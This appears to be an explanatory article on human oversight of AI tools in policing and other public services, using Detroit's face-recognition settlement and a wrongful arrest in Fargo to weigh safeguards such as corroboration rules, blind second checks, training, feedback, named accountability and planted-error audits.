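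Under the settlement, a face match and a lineup identification together are no longer enough for an arrest or a warrant request. Police need further independent and reliable evidence, such as phone data or DNA, and two senior officers must approve in writing. There are new rules for lineups too:

- A supervisor must confirm beforehand that independent evidence links the suspect to the crime.
- The witness must have seen the culprit in person.
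- The photograph that the face search returned may not appear in the lineup.
- An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time.

The city may not weaken these protections for four years, and the court can enforce them.

Since then, Detroit police have almost stopped using the technology. They ran about 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and only one of those nine produced a lead. The department attributes the fall to the new rules. Williams's lawyers welcome the decline, but it makes the corroboration rule hard to evaluate, because with one lead in a year there would probably be no wrongful arrest even if detectives checked nothing.

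The number of violent crimes that went unsolved for lack of a search is just as hard to measure, because the department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often its searches led to arrests or convictions. The settlement also required the department to audit every arrest or warrant since 2017 that followed a face search, to see whether independent evidence supported it. The department has finished the audit, which could show how often the old rule failed, but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary.

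### Judging before seeing the AI result

In a forensic procedure called sequential unmasking, a DNA analyst interprets the crime scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. The analyst therefore cannot unconsciously read that profile into an ambiguous sample, and any later change to the interpretation is visible in the notes.

The EDPS paper describes a similar choice for second checks. One person can review another's decision, or both can judge without knowing what the other concluded. Reviewing takes less effort to organise, but the first judgement can influence the second. Detroit's second examiner has to corroborate a lead that a colleague has already developed, so even a conscientious examiner starts out knowing which candidate the colleague chose. The force could instead give both examiners the full list of candidates and compare their choices.

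The experiments on labelled face pairs and on the timing of advice support withholding the result. So does the Colorado trial, in which investigators did not receive the risk score. None of these studies tested sequential unmasking itself in a police force or hospital.

The detective may have no suspect to judge independently until the search gives her a name, but she can watch the footage first and write down the culprit's height, build and tattoos. The analyst can also withhold his opinion of the match until she has looked for other evidence. These steps take too long for a gunshot alert. Also, a person who isn't shown a score cannot notice when it is wrong.

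Baum and Laux also argue that a clinician who has worked with a warning system for years may have absorbed its criteria for a dangerous case, so hiding today's score from her would not make her judgement fully independent.

### Training for both groups

Under the settlement, every new Detroit detective learns how face recognition works, which features of a picture make a result unreliable, and why a match alone is not enough to identify someone. Trained face examiners teach the course to detective units that use the technology, so these detectives learn from people who know how to produce the results they receive.

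The EDPS recommends showing trainees cases in which the system was wrong, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. But the physicians in Pakistan still followed ChatGPT's errors after 20 hours of training on AI. Sterz and colleagues also report that training overseers has had inconsistent benefits.

Training can teach the detective to ask for information that somebody left out of an email, but it can't supply that information. System users need a different course. An analyst who has read a warrant application based on his phrase "possible match" will probably choose his words more carefully next time. Both courses take staff away from casework, and forces have to repeat them as people change jobs.

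### Telling system users what happened

An analyst who never hears how a case ended cannot learn which of his matches were wrong. The hiring and banking professionals in the European Commission's experiment complained of the same lack of feedback on their own decisions.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and gave feedback on at least five a week. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback before letting it change the assistant, so the researchers used it to update the model only once. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their corrections mattered. They liked a redesigned screen that let them choose which conversations to read and let them share examples with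 each other, but their doubts remained. Faas and colleagues concluded that better software cannot make up for the lack of any visible effect. The study was small, and its tutors wanted to know only whether the AI improved, whereas analysts would also want to know whether they had judged correctly.

Airport security has a way to give screeners feedback when real errors are rare. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. Real outcomes arrive more slowly and are harder to interpret. Prosecutors may drop charges against a guilty man for lack of evidence, and an innocent man may plead guilty, so a police force that recorded every conviction as a correct match would give its analysts some incorrect feedback.

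### Naming the people who answer for use and performance

Under *Accountability*, guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), each government agency should name who is responsible for how it uses an AI system's outputs, who is responsible for monitoring the system's performance, and who is responsible for the system's data. Where feasible, one person should not hold all three roles. On a related page, the DTA advises agencies to consider what information decision-makers need and what record to keep of their reasoning.

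Naming who is accountable addresses the problem of many hands, because each person knows beforehand what they will have to explain. Accountability also reduced errors in the flight experiments. But naming two people can create the same problem. When Gaube and colleagues set out the roles in a hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other.

None of the three Australian roles specifically covers the handover. In a police force, the head of investigations might answer for arrests and the head of the imaging unit for the accuracy of searches, while neither answered for a two-word email handing over a result. An agency could easily fix this by giving one of them that duty in writing. If the two groups belong to different organisations, they would first have to agree on who should have it.

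### Putting both roles in one person

If the detective ran the search herself, she would not depend on an analyst to pass on the details. She would know which picture she had used and how close the other candidates were. Allegheny County's call screeners ran their tool themselves, and they often did not follow its scores when they were wrong.

Baum and Laux warn that someone who runs a process may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, one detective ran the search and pursued the arrest, which shows that combining the roles does not guarantee a better investigation. Specialist examiners made far fewer errors than untrained people when comparing faces, so a force that gave every detective a login would lose that advantage. If one person must hold both roles, Baum and Laux suggest that an independent person review the pattern of decisions.

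The detective could also sit beside the analyst while he searches. She would learn what he saw, but she would also learn whether he thought the faces matched, so her own opinion would no longer be independent. She would do better to leave that comparison to him and check where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

In a 2022 study of 41 policy documents, Ben Green found that governments often call for human discretion over AI. He objects, as Sterz and colleagues summarise it, that the evidence suggests people may be ineffective at supervising these systems, so promising oversight can serve mainly to legitimise flawed ones.

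The EDPS paper makes a similar case by listing a dozen wrong assumptions about oversight. One is that people who are allowed to override a system are able to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. Another assumption is that overseers will want to prevent harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments. Employees could correct false debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers rewarded volume. Better handover records would have done little in either case, since the Polish advisers lacked practical authority and the Australian employees had the wrong incentives.

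These are good reasons to distrust untested oversight, but institutions can test oversight before they rely on it, as Green proposes. A police force could plant searches for people it knows are not in the database, so that every candidate the system returns is wrong. It could then count how often analysts pass on a name and how often detectives and supervisors would request a warrant. It would stop each test before anyone contacted the person named.

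A perfect score is stronger evidence when more errors are planted. If the staff catch all of 60 planted errors, the force can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in twenty, because staff who missed one in twenty would catch all 60 only about 5% of the time. With 20 planted errors, staff who missed one in twenty would still catch them all 36% of the time.

Agreement rates are a poor substitute for testing staff with planted errors. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The police could have been trusting the system blindly, or its recommendations could have been good. Planting errors can help show which, although staff who suspect a test may take more care than usual. An organisation also has to decide in advance what it will do if its staff fail, or the test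 becomes another way to reassure the public.

### Would these measures have prevented the Fargo arrest?

After Fargo's detectives received Angela Lipps's name, one of them looked at her social media accounts and driving licence photograph, and wrote in the charging document that she appeared to be the suspect, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. According to court documents described in the same report, Fargo police used face recognition to help identify the woman in the surveillance video. In fact, West Fargo had run the search, using the photograph on a fake ID.

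| Arrangement | Would it have prevented the arrest? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handover record | Probably | It would have shown which picture West Fargo used |
| One gate for alerts | No | The problem was a requested search result, not an alert |
| Corroboration rule | Very probably | No evidence made public places Lipps in North Dakota |
| Judging first | Possibly | A written description of the woman in the bank might have ruled Lipps out |
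| Training | Possibly | The detectives might have asked about the picture |
| Feedback to system users | No | It would have come after the arrest |
| Named people | Probably not | Fargo's senior officers did not know West Fargo had the software |
| One person in both roles | Possibly | The detective would have known which picture it was, but might still have trusted the match |

With a proper record, the detectives would probably have sent the surveillance pictures to the state intelligence centre much sooner and might have learned of the other potential suspects before seeking a warrant.

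The corroboration rule would have worked only if somebody other than the detective decided what counted as corroboration. Fargo's police chief said investigators had taken steps independent of AI, and they may have thought that looking at her photographs was one of those steps. Detroit's form lists acceptable evidence, including DNA, fingerprints and phone records. But it also has three boxes marked "other", where a detective could have entered the photographs, so a supervisor would still have had to reject them.

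Detroit's rules would have barred the search, because they allow face recognition only for serious violent crimes and home invasions, and Lipps was suspected of fraud. They would also have required a formal agreement between the two departments. Barring the search is the surest protection, but it would also have kept the police from using the technology to find the real culprit.

None of the eight arrangements would have helped Lipps much once she was in jail, because they mainly affect what happens before an arrest. She needed someone to test the case against her soon after officers in Tennessee detained her. The authorities agreed to drop the charges eleven days after her lawyer told the prosecutor about her bank records, and a detective could have asked for those records in July.
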